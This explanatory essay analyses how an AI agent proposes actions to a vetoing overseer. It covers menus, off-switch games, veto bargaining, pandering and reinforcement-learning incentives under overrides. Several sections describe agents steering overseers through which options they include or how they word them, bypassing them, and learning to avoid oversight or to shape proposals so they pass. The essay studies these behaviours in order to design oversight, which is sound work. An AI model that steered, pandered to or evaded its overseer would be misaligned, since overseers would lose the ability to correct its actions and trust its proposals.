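# Designing the interface between a proposing AI and a vetoing overseer

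## Four ways to put a decision before an overseer

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. People who use agents often want a say before the agent does something they cannot undo, so developers add a checkpoint where an overseer, either a person or another program, can refuse what the agent proposes. The agent can present one action, a ranked list, a menu, or a request to choose freely within limits. The designer's choice of format affects who really decides, how much the overseer has to read, and what the agent's developers can learn from the overseer's answers.

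The AI system that puts forward what it wants to do is the *proposer*. The person or program that can refuse is the *overseer*, and a refusal that stops a proposed action is a *veto*. The *fallback* is whatever happens when the overseer has refused every proposal. Proposer and overseer go round the same loop each time:

1. The proposer takes in the situation and puts forward one action or several.
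2. The overseer answers, by accepting, refusing, picking one or setting limits.
3. The system carries out an action that the answer allows, or else the fallback.
4. Developers may use the answer to train the proposer, and the loop starts again from the new situation.

The last step is optional and can happen immediately. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) surveys software in which people and programs analyse data together. One system it describes proposes merging or splitting groups of documents. When the user clicks "accept", the system makes the change and updates its models.

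### One task in four forms

Suppose an office's shared drive is nearly full and someone asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes. The overseer is the office manager. The agent finds four actions, each of them enough on its own, and prefers them in this order:

| Action | Space freed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete backups older than 90 days | 600 GB | Nobody can undo it |
| Clear the video software's cache | 220 GB | The software rebuilds the cache slowly |
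| Move finished footage to an archive server | 400 GB | Old links to the footage stop working |
| Compress last year's project folders | 240 GB | The folders open more slowly |

The manager knows something the agent does not: the old backups hold the only copies of some client contracts.

With a *single proposal*, the proposer offers one action for the overseer to approve or reject. The manager reads one line about deleting backups, remembers the contracts and refuses. The agent then proposes deleting the cache instead, and the manager approves without ever hearing about the footage.

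A *ranked list* contains several actions in the proposer's order of preference, and the overseer normally takes the first acceptable one. The manager rejects the backups, accepts the cache and stops reading. A series of single proposals would have produced the same outcome, provided the agent made them in the same order and the manager judged each one the same way. The list saves a round of messages and lets the manager look at the lower-ranked options.

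In an *offered set*, the proposer supplies several actions and the overseer chooses one. The manager now compares all four and picks the footage, because the video team closed that project a month ago and nobody follows the links any more. The cache would also have been acceptable, but the manager does better here by choosing the best action offered instead of accepting the first tolerable one, as with a ranked list.

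A *permitted set* also contains several actions, but the overseer approves them in advance and the proposer makes the final choice. The agent asks whether it may use any of the four methods. The manager rejects the one involving backups and approves the other three. That night the agent clears the cache, which it prefers to the other two, and the manager finds out in the morning.

An offered set and a permitted set can look identical on the screen, but the overseer makes the final choice from an offered set, while the proposer makes it from a permitted set. This changes what the overseer has to check. A terrible option in an offered set does no harm unless the overseer picks it, so they can stop checking once they have found one good action. They have to check every option in a permitted set, because the proposer may carry out a terrible one that they overlooked.

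If the set contains one action, both forms reduce to a single proposal. They differ more as the set grows, and a permitted set can grow very large because a rule can describe it. "Delete anything in the cache folder that nobody has opened for 30 days" might cover forty thousand files, and the manager will not read their names. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that a program can check an action against an explicit rule in constant time and without ambiguity. They also illustrate the limits of such rules with a case much like the shared drive. Whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project directory depends on how the project is structured and how its owner works, and a file name pattern doesn't include that information.

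Both approaches are common. Of the 21 AI agent products that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 ask users to approve individual operations and 16 let users set boundaries, such as which directories the agent may access, so at least ten do both.

### When the overseer refuses everything, or does not answer

The fallback can be to do nothing, to carry out a default that someone judged safe beforehand, or to let the proposer try again. Doing nothing is often harmful, and a bad fallback gives the proposer leverage. If the drive will fill up at six o'clock and people will lose their work, the manager may accept a mediocre proposal because refusing is worse.

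Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the collision avoidance system on airliners, which gives the pilots a single instruction, such as "climb", when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. The system Inagaki described could not carry out the manoeuvre itself, so if a pilot refused or froze, the fallback was to hold course towards the other aircraft.

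If the proposer can try again without limit, it can keep returning until a tired overseer gives in.

A designer also has to decide how the agent should treat silence. Suppose the agent's message about the backups arrives on Friday evening, after the manager has gone home. The contracts are gone by Saturday if silence counts as consent, and the drive stays full all weekend if it counts as refusal. A designer can mix the two rules, for instance by letting the agent clear the cache after an hour without an answer but requiring an explicit yes for anything irreversible. Silence is also poor training data, because the manager may have agreed or may never have seen the message.

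Permitted sets have a built-in rule for silence, since the approval stays in force until someone withdraws it. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes boundaries in agent products widen over time, because each click on "always allow" extends them and no product they examined has a principled way of narrowing them again. Automatic overseers mostly avoid the problem of silence. A *shield*, which is a program that checks actions against a formal safety rule and a model of the environment, always returns an answer, though it still needs a fallback.

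### The 1978 scale of automation

Engineers worked on these distinctions long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. Machines that could do such work alone were not available, so the two engineers laid out a range of arrangements between full human control and full automation. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, the original table of these arrangements ran to three pages and divided each one into six functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it.

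Most later work uses a condensed list of ten levels. Inagaki reprints a version that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them down to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, and levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the computer acts when the human doesn't respond.

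Copies of the list differ on level 3. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, credit the levels to the 1978 report and describe level 3 as the computer giving options and suggesting one. In the version in SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, the computer "prioritizes" the alternatives, which is close to a ranked list. Sheridan's 1992 wording narrows all the options to a few at this level, but it is less certain that the 1978 wording did.

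None of these versions includes the permitted set, probably because the original table, according to its title as quoted by Johnson and colleagues, covers decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". A permission that governs many later choices does not fit into one step. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) comes closer to including it. The paper deals with systems that people and machines control jointly, such as partly automated cars, and defines each level of automation by the set of actions open to the machine.

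Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested whether it matters who selects when the computer generates the options. Using their own ten-level scale of automation, they had thirty students eliminate coloured boxes on a display before the boxes reached its centre. At one level the computer generated the options, the human selected one and the computer carried it out, much as with an offered set. At another the computer also made the selection. The number of tasks the students handled did not differ significantly between these two levels. This result is about throughput in a simple game with known rewards, where the students had no private knowledge like the manager's knowledge of the contracts.

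Critics object to ranking the levels on a single scale. Johnson and colleagues note that finding options looks like a smaller role for the computer than selecting one. But if the computer filters the options, and the human has no other way to find out what was possible, it is unclear who holds the power. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects the single scale because it makes more automation look like less human control, and proposes two separate dimensions so that a design can aim for both high automation and high human control. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

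### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

The old scale leaves out learning. It describes a level 5 computer that stays the same however many times it is refused, but a modern proposer may change in response to refusals. We need a few terms to describe how it changes.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. The rule often assigns probabilities to actions. When a drive is full, for example, the agent's policy might propose deleting backups 70% of the time and clearing the cache 20% of the time. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, such as +1 for freeing the space and −10 for destroying a file that someone needed. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

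The algorithm usually aims for the total reward over time, called the *return*, and counts later rewards for less. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, deleting the backups earns +1 at once, and the −10 for the lost contracts arrives two steps later. The return is 1 − 8.1 = −7.1, and training pushes the policy away from deletion. If nobody thought to include the −10, the return is +1 and training pushes the other way. The reward is only the developers' attempt to write down what they want.

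A veto can affect training in two ways. It changes which action is taken, and therefore which rewards follow. Developers can also penalize each veto directly, say with a reward of −1. A policy trained on that penalty may learn to propose better actions, or to describe the same actions more attractively.

### Four measures

*Autonomy kept* is how much of the final choice stays with the agent. With a permitted set, the agent chooses among all the approved actions. With a single proposal, it still has some choice, because the manager would have accepted three of the four actions and the agent decides which of those three to propose first. With an offered set, the agent controls only which actions to offer.

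The *learning signal* is what the proposer or its trainers can learn about the overseer's wishes from the answers. The number of possible answers sets a rough upper limit on this information. A single proposal has two possible answers, which carry at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. An offered set of four actions has five (one of the four, or none), for at most 2.3 bits. A ranked list of four also has five, but they mean something different. Picking the footage from an offered set shows that the manager preferred it to the other three actions, but not whether the others were acceptable. Accepting the second item on a ranked list shows that the first was unacceptable, but leaves the third and fourth unjudged. If the manager marks each member of a permitted set of four as approved or vetoed, there are sixteen possible answers and up to four bits, but the answers don't show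 which approved action is best. Real answers carry less information than these limits allow. For example, an overseer who says yes to 95% of single proposals conveys about 0.3 bits per answer.

*Workload* is the number of decisions the overseer must make and the time and attention each one takes. Single proposals are quick to read, but there can be many of them. Wang and colleagues describe how one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts. This can cause *approval fatigue*, in which a person scrutinises requests less carefully as they answer more of them.

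*Steering* means influencing the overseer's decision through which options the proposer includes and how it orders or describes them, rather than through the merits of the action. An agent can steer the overseer towards clearing the cache by leaving the footage off the menu, or by listing it with the warning "may break links across the organisation". A policy rewarded for approvals during training can end up steering without any intent to do so.

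Improving one measure tends to worsen another. A longer menu makes it harder for the agent to steer the decision by leaving options out, and it gives trainers more information, but the manager has to read it, and a manager who skims will rely on the agent's order and descriptions. A permitted set spares the manager dozens of prompts by letting the agent make the final choice. Wang and colleagues rated five kinds of safeguard for AI agents on user burden and security, using their own judgement rather than measurements, and found none that combined a low burden with strong security.

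## Formal models of what a veto and a choice are worth

The trade-offs between autonomy, workload and steering are hard to judge by intuition. A formal model specifies exactly what the proposer and the overseer know and want, so the value of a veto or an extra option can be calculated. That value depends mostly on whether the two want the same thing. The easiest case to start with is a proposer that wants whatever the overseer wants but isn't sure what that is.

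### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. The robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to make the human as well off as possible. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. Waiting therefore amounts to making a single proposal, with doing nothing as the fallback.

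Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs. Without asking, the robot can get the larger of that and 0, or max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The result is worth max(*U*, 0) in each case, and E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. But max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

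E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and disappears only when the robot is certain of the sign. If the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 9.8 and waiting has an expected value of 9.9.

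The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. Compared with acting at once, waiting now gains

E[−*U*(1 − π(*U*))]

which is the harm the human prevents minus the good the human prevents. This can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

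σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if it is uncertain and the human is discerning, but not if it is confident and the human overrules it more or less at random.

Whether a robot has reason to bypass its overseer depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. If the overseer approves every good action but misses many bad ones, a robot that would otherwise act has no reason to bypass them, because waiting for approval still prevents a little harm and blocks no good actions. An overseer who refuses good actions does give the robot a reason. A cooperative proposer therefore has the least reason to avoid an overseer who rubber-stamps its proposals, even though that overseer protects people least.

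Later papers drop some of the simplifying assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates *U* from it. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep the switch working only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

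In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

### What a second option adds

The off-switch game has one action. Suppose there are two, A and B, and doing nothing is worth 0. A is worth +4 or −4 and B is worth +8 or −4, with each action's two values equally likely and the actions independent. The proposer knows only these odds, while the overseer sees the true value of any action they check.

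If nobody checks anything, the proposer should do B, which is worth 2 on average. The other possibilities are:

| What the proposer puts forward | Average value | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | 4 | 1 |
| A first, then B | 4 | 1.5 |
| B first, then A | 5 | 1.5 |
| A and B together, overseer picks | 5 | 2 |

A is good half the time, so A alone is worth ½ × 4 = 2. If the overseer refuses A and then checks B, that adds ½ × ½ × 8 = 2, and the second check happens only half the time. With a free choice, the overseer takes B whenever it is good, which contributes 4, and takes A in the quarter of cases where only A is good, which contributes 1.

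The value of a ranked list depends on its order. Proposing B alone is as valuable as proposing A and then B, and it requires fewer checks. Putting B first gives the list the full value of a free choice, because a good B always beats a good A and the overseer loses nothing by stopping there. If A could turn out to be worth 10, the list would fall short of a free choice, because an overseer who took the first acceptable action would sometimes settle for 8.

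The value of a permitted set also depends on how the proposer ranks the actions. If the overseer checks both actions and lets the proposer choose among the approved ones, the average is 5 when the proposer prefers B and 4 when it prefers A, even though the overseer does two checks in both cases.

All of this assumes an overseer who never errs. Suppose instead that they approve every good proposal and also 86% of the harmful ones, which is a catch rate of 14%. (How often people really catch harmful proposals is a question for experiments.) The value of proposing A alone falls from 2 to

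½ × 4 − ½ × 0.86 × 4 = 0.28

The value of proposing B alone falls from 4 to 2.28, only 0.28 more than the proposer would get by doing B unchecked. So if each check takes time and attention worth more than 0.28, the overseer would do better not to check B. With a perfect overseer, that threshold is 2.

Extra options are also worth little with the careless overseer. Adding A as a second choice after B is worth 1 with a perfect overseer but only about 0.02 with the careless one, who has nearly always approved B already. For an overseer like this, improving the proposer's first choice helps far more than lengthening the list.

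### When the proposer knows something the overseer doesn't

An overseer may not see the true value of an action, since the agent has often read files or run tests that the overseer hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an assistant who each have different partial information, and finds that a perfectly cooperative assistant should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human.

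Their example is about deleting files. The user's computer runs either an old or a new version of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

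If the assistant always asks only "may I run the code?", the user refuses on the old system, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on the new system, where it is worth +2 on average. The overall average is 1. The assistant can do better by running old code without asking, since it can at worst fail harmlessly, and asking only about new code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is new, and approves it only on the new system. The average rises to 1.75.

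The problem disappears if the assistant says in its request which code it has. The user then approves exactly the right combinations, the average is 2, and always asking is optimal again. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can safely make the whole decision. They also construct cases in which partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange short messages, make the assistant ask less often. The description attached to a proposal can therefore matter as much as the right to refuse it.

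Sometimes the fact that the agent is asking at all can carry the message. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the floor operator cannot see. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and values the retrieval at +430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not. That averages out at

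0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

so the operator would let it go ahead. If they treat the robot's request as routine, they will approve it. The robot can predict this, and because asking has a cost of 100, it doesn't ask. The stack comes down, even though the robot knew about the danger and the operator had the power to stop it.

Suppose instead that both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and they call off the retrieval. Tong calculates that this arrangement is worth an extra 96 per decision on average, even if there is only a 50% chance that the operator would object to the hazard. Without this understanding, the operator can still learn about hazards by seeing stacks topple. An agent that asks about everything loses the benefit because the operator can't infer danger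 from its requests. Tong recommends making requests either credible as warnings or rare enough to be informative.

Tong's model and an earlier one in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) both let the agent decide whether to ask and the human decide whether to scrutinise, and in both the human can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati look for conditions under which such an agent can safely be given more freedom. Roughly, if the agent's and the human's payoffs move together when either changes its behaviour, and asking is a burden on the agent, then the human doesn't lose whenever the agent gains by acting alone more often. They present these conditions as targets for whoever sets the burdens and penalties, and don't claim that the conditions hold on their own.

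### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

A proposer may have aims of its own, for example because its training rewarded freeing space but not keeping files. Political scientists and economists have studied this situation since Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model of a legislature that sends a bill to someone who can veto it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) sets out and extends that model.

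Suppose an agent proposes to delete some share of an archive, from 0 to 1, and deletes nothing if the overseer refuses. The agent's ideal share is 1. The overseer's ideal share is *v*, and the overseer prefers shares closer to *v*. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer (here the agent) knows *v* and makes one final offer.

If *v* is 0.3, the overseer will accept anything up to 0.6, because 0.6 is as far from 0.3 as deleting nothing is. So the proposer offers 0.6 and takes all the benefit of the deal, leaving the overseer no better off than if they had refused. If *v* is 0.5 or more, the proposer offers 1 and the overseer accepts. The veto limits how far the proposer can go, but it doesn't get the overseer the outcome they want.

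Kartik and colleagues make the proposer unsure of *v* and let it offer a menu. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its ideal. The overseer accepts a single offer *a* if *v* is at least *a*/2, which has probability 1 − *a*/2. Compared with deleting nothing, an accepted offer gains the proposer 1 − (1 − *a*)², or 2*a* − *a*². Its expected gain is therefore

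(1 − *a*/2)(2*a* − *a*²)

This is highest at *a* = 2/3, where the overseer accepts if *v* is at least 1/3 and the proposer gains 16/27, about 0.593.

Now let the proposer offer every share from 0 to 1. The overseer picks *v*, and the proposer's expected gain is 1 − E[(1 − *v*)²] = 2/3. Both sides do better than with the single offer. A menu of only two shares, 0.4 and 0.8, already captures most of the improvement:

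| Offer | Proposer's expected gain | Overseer's expected loss | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 only | 0.593 | 0.037 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.013 | 1 in 5 |
| Any share from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0 | None |

For comparison, the overseer's expected loss is 0.333 if the agent never deletes anything. Most of the overseer's benefit therefore comes from receiving any reasonable offer, and the rest comes from the menu.

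The proposer gives up so much to avoid a refusal, because with squared losses, deleting nothing is far worse for it than a compromise. Kartik and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, no other arrangement, even one that uses lotteries, is better for the proposer. The benefit of offering a choice disappears if the proposer's loss is proportional to distance, because offering only 1 and offering the full menu then give it the same expected gain of 0.5.

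### Why closer agreement can mean less choice

Kartik and colleagues find that a proposer offers the overseer a narrower menu when their ideals are more likely to be close, because the proposer then faces less risk of a veto.

For example, suppose losses are still proportional and high values of *v* are more likely than low ones, with density 2*v*. An overseer who sees only an offer of 1 accepts it three times in four, so the proposer gains 0.75 on average. The full menu would give the proposer only 0.67, because overseers who would have accepted 1 now choose something lower. If low values are more likely instead, with density 2(1 − *v*), the proposer gains at most 0.30 from a single offer and 0.33 from the full menu.

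Economists get the opposite result when the overseer, in effect, sets the options from which the proposer may choose. In work going back to Holmström in the 1970s and 1980s, a principal lets an agent choose because the agent knows more, and gives it more freedom the closer their preferences are. Trust therefore widens this permitted set, even though it narrows the set of options that a self-interested proposer offers an overseer.

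Better information about the overseer can have a similar effect. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, the proposer's estimate of *v* centres on 0.45. As the proposer becomes more certain, the lowest share on its menu approaches 0.9, the most that an overseer with an ideal of 0.45 would accept. When a proposer learns from a signal what the overseer wants, it also learns the most it can propose without being vetoed, and which of these matters depends on the proposer's aims.

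### Proposing again after a refusal

A menu like this works only if the proposer sticks to it. If the proposer can make a better offer later, the overseer has a reason to refuse acceptable proposals and wait. Economists have long known that sellers who cannot commit to their prices face the same problem, because patient buyers wait for a cut and the seller loses nearly all bargaining power. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that a proposer facing a veto can escape this problem.

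Suppose the overseer wants the agent to delete either 0.4 or 0.7 of the archive, and the proposer thinks 0.7 is much more likely. Losses are again proportional to distance. If the proposer could commit to one menu, it would offer a choice between 0.4 and 1. An overseer who wants 0.4 takes 0.4. One who wants 0.7 is equally far from both options and takes 1 if we break the tie in the proposer's favour.

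Without commitment, asking for 1 and coming down if the overseer refuses does not work. After a refusal, the proposer would drop to 0.8, the most that the 0.4 overseer accepts. The 0.7 overseer expects this and prefers 0.8 to 1, so it refuses the first offer too.

Ali and colleagues' proposer can instead open with an offer just below 0.4. An overseer who wants 0.4 accepts it, while one who wants 0.7 refuses and so reveals what they want. The proposer can then ask for 1 and hold out for it, since the overseer can't be the one who wants 0.4. Ali and colleagues call this *leapfrogging*. A price-cutting seller can't do it, because every buyer would accept a low opening price. It works here because some overseers refuse a deletion that is smaller than they want.

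They prove that, under certain conditions and with patient players, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer does almost as well as if it could commit to its whole strategy in advance. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own.) In some other equilibria, the proposer concedes quickly and the overseer gets nearly their ideal outcome, unless that ideal is extreme. The proposer may then do worse than if it could make only one final offer. The rules alone don't determine which equilibrium occurs, so the outcome depends heavily on how each side expects the other to behave.

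A refusal therefore requests something better, but it can also signal what the overseer would tolerate. A manager who turns down a plan to delete a few files may have told the agent that they would put up with deleting many.

### Options the overseer never sees

In these bargaining models, the overseer knows what the proposer could have offered. But an agent that searches for its own options can withhold some of them. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) consider an overseer who can judge any proposed project but doesn't know which others exist. They define *regret* as the difference between the best available project's value to the overseer and the value the overseer actually gets, and look for the rule that minimizes the worst-case regret.

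Suppose one project is worth 1 to the proposer and ½ to the overseer. If the overseer always approves it, the proposer may be hiding another project worth 1 to the overseer and 0 to the proposer, and the regret is ½. If the overseer always refuses it, the project may have been the only one available, and the regret is again ½.

Tossing a coin reduces the overseer's regret if the proposer may submit more than one project. When the first project comes alone, the overseer approves it with probability ½. When both arrive together, the overseer chooses each with probability ½. The proposer's expected payoff is ½ either way, so it has no reason to hide anything, and the overseer's regret is ¼ in both cases. Guo and Shmaya show that when neither side is guaranteed any minimum benefit from a project, the worst-case regret over all possible projects is also ½ with one proposal and ¼ with several.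 Two proposals are enough to get the whole improvement: the project the proposer would have submitted alone and the overseer's favourite.

They also point out that when the proposer may submit only one project and the overseer follows a fixed rule without randomising, the single proposal is in effect a choice from a permitted set. The proposer submits its favourite of the projects the rule would approve. In *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, the overseer announces such a set and revises it over many rounds, without knowing beforehand how many options the proposer has or how good they are.

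### Pandering

Even a proposer that agrees with the overseer about which option is best may not recommend it. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who knows the value of each option and a decision maker who doesn't know it and can't check. Any given option is worth the same to both of them. They disagree only about the fallback, which is worth something to the decision maker and nothing to the adviser. An agent that earns reward only for completed tasks is in much the same position as the adviser.

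In their example, option 1 is worth 1 or 7 and option 2 is worth 4 or 6, all equally likely. Option 2 is worth more on average, 5 against 4. But an honest adviser recommends option 1 only when it is worth 7. A recommendation of option 2 means only that option 1 is worth 1, so option 2 is still worth 5 on average. If the fallback is worth 5.2, an overseer who trusts the adviser accepts a recommendation of option 1 and refuses a recommendation of option 2.

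The adviser now has a reason to recommend option 1 even when it is worth 1, since 1 is better than nothing. But if it always did so, the overseer would stop believing it. Che and colleagues find a balance between these pressures. For example, with a fallback of 5.2, the adviser recommends option 1 a third of the time when option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 4. The overseer always accepts option 1 when it is recommended, but accepts option 2 only one time in four. This bias towards the option that looks better when recommended is called *pandering*. As a result, the overseer and adviser sometimes get 1 when both would be better off with 4.

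The overseer averages 5.75 under this arrangement. If the fallback were worth only 5, the adviser could be honest, and the overseer would accept every recommendation and average 6. A better fallback can therefore leave the overseer worse off, because the adviser works harder to avoid it. Once the fallback is worth more than 5.5, the overseer refuses everything.

Giving up the veto would also bring the average back to 6, since the adviser would then choose the better option. Che and colleagues prove that whenever pandering occurs in their model, the overseer does better by letting the adviser decide than by listening to its recommendations. Pandering persists, though to a lesser degree, even if the overseer can commit to the best possible rule for responding to recommendations. Being able to check the recommended option's value would remove it. This is a strong argument for spending an overseer's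 time on verifying a proposal rather than second-guessing why the agent made it.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Commitment is easier for software than for people. A developer can write code that gives an agent one menu and no second attempt, and Kartik and colleagues' results then apply fairly directly. An agent that can revise its plan after each refusal is closer to the model of Ali and colleagues. Under Guo and Shmaya's rule, the overseer must commit to sometimes refusing a project they would gain from. A program can follow such a rule, but a manager who sees a useful proposal will probably just approve it.

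*Iterated Revelation* (2023) offers a partial solution. It models a decision maker, such as a regulator reviewing mergers, who can't imagine every option an expert might propose. Even so, the best efficient procedure doesn't require the decision maker to promise in advance which options they will approve. This suits the oversight of AI agents, because overseers can seldom list the possible actions beforehand. But the basic model still assumes that both sides know what a project is worth once it is proposed, and an overseer who reads one line about deleting backups may not know what that action is worth.

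The bargaining models also place every action on a single line. Leapfrogging depends on this, because refusing a small deletion has to mean that the overseer wants a larger one. But if the overseer refuses one of the four ways of freeing space on the office drive, the agent learns little about the other three, so it would have much less to gain from a deliberately modest first offer.

The assumption that vetoes are free is the least realistic one here. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the off-switch game require free feedback, and credit Freedman and Gleave with showing this in 2022. In practice, every proposal, good or bad, takes some of the overseer's attention, and the delay to the task may also harm the overseer. Ali and colleagues assume that the players are equally impatient, but an agent can repeat a request with almost no effort, which probably gives it an advantage.

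The effort of reading options also weakens the case for long menus. In the archive example, offering every possible share instead of two well-chosen ones reduces the overseer's expected loss by only 0.013. If the effort of comparing the extra options outweighs that reduction, the overseer is better off with two.

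## How a learning system adapts when its actions are overruled

In the models above, the proposer already knows the payoffs and works out from them how to treat the overseer. A system that learns by trial and error has to learn this too, and it can learn the wrong thing. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing for the trip. The person only wants to keep it dry. But if training treats the shutdowns as part of the task, going outside earns an average of only 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay in and sort boxes even though the outdoor work matters more.

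Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it during training, it eventually learns to do what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this work to almost any kind of override, including vetoes.

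### The modified-action Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It specifies the possible situations (called states), the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It takes for granted that whatever action the policy selects is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding one function:

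P_A(*a* | π, *s*)

This is the probability that the system carries out action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals the probability that π gives *a* in *s*.

Suppose the office agent's policy proposes deleting the backups 70% of the time, clearing the cache 20% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time, and the manager blocks the deletion. P_A then depends on the fallback, even though the policy stays the same. If the agent draws again from the remaining actions, P_A is 67% (0.2/0.3) for clearing the cache and 17% for each of the other two. If the agent does nothing instead, P_A is 70% for doing nothing, and the other figures don't change.

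P_A can also depend on the policy as a whole. For example, before letting the agent act, an overseer might simulate its behavior in other situations or inspect its neural network.

When overrides reduce an agent's reward, training can teach it to avoid them in two ways. It can move towards situations with less oversight, which Langlois and Everitt call an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also shape its current proposal, or the policy behind it, so that the overseer doesn't veto the proposal, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. Despite its name, the second category includes proposing something the overseer actually prefers, as well as making a bad proposal look good.

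An algorithm can have either incentive only if the policy it learns would change when the overseer's behaviour changed. Whether the policy would change depends on the algorithm's objective.

### Why the algorithms respond differently

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the common training objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they don't.

The simplest objective is to maximise total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy, adding up the reward each one earns and shifting towards those that earned more. The algorithm does not account for the overseer separately, so any change that raises the total counts as an improvement. This gives it incentives both to avoid oversight and to slip past it.

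The other algorithms estimate *action values*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return an agent can expect if it carries out action *a* in state *s* and then continues. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of what comes next)

The algorithms differ in how they value what comes next:

| Algorithm | Value of what comes next | Moves towards less oversight? | Shapes proposals to pass? |
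|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Not used; compares total rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | *Q* of the best action in the next state | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | *Q* of an action drawn from the policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | *Q* of the action the system actually carries out | Yes | No |

All three value-based algorithms update the estimate for the action the system carried out. If the agent proposes deleting the backups and the manager's veto means that nothing happens, the algorithm uses the result to update its estimate for doing nothing. The estimate for deletion doesn't change, so the veto gives the agent no reason to disguise its proposal.

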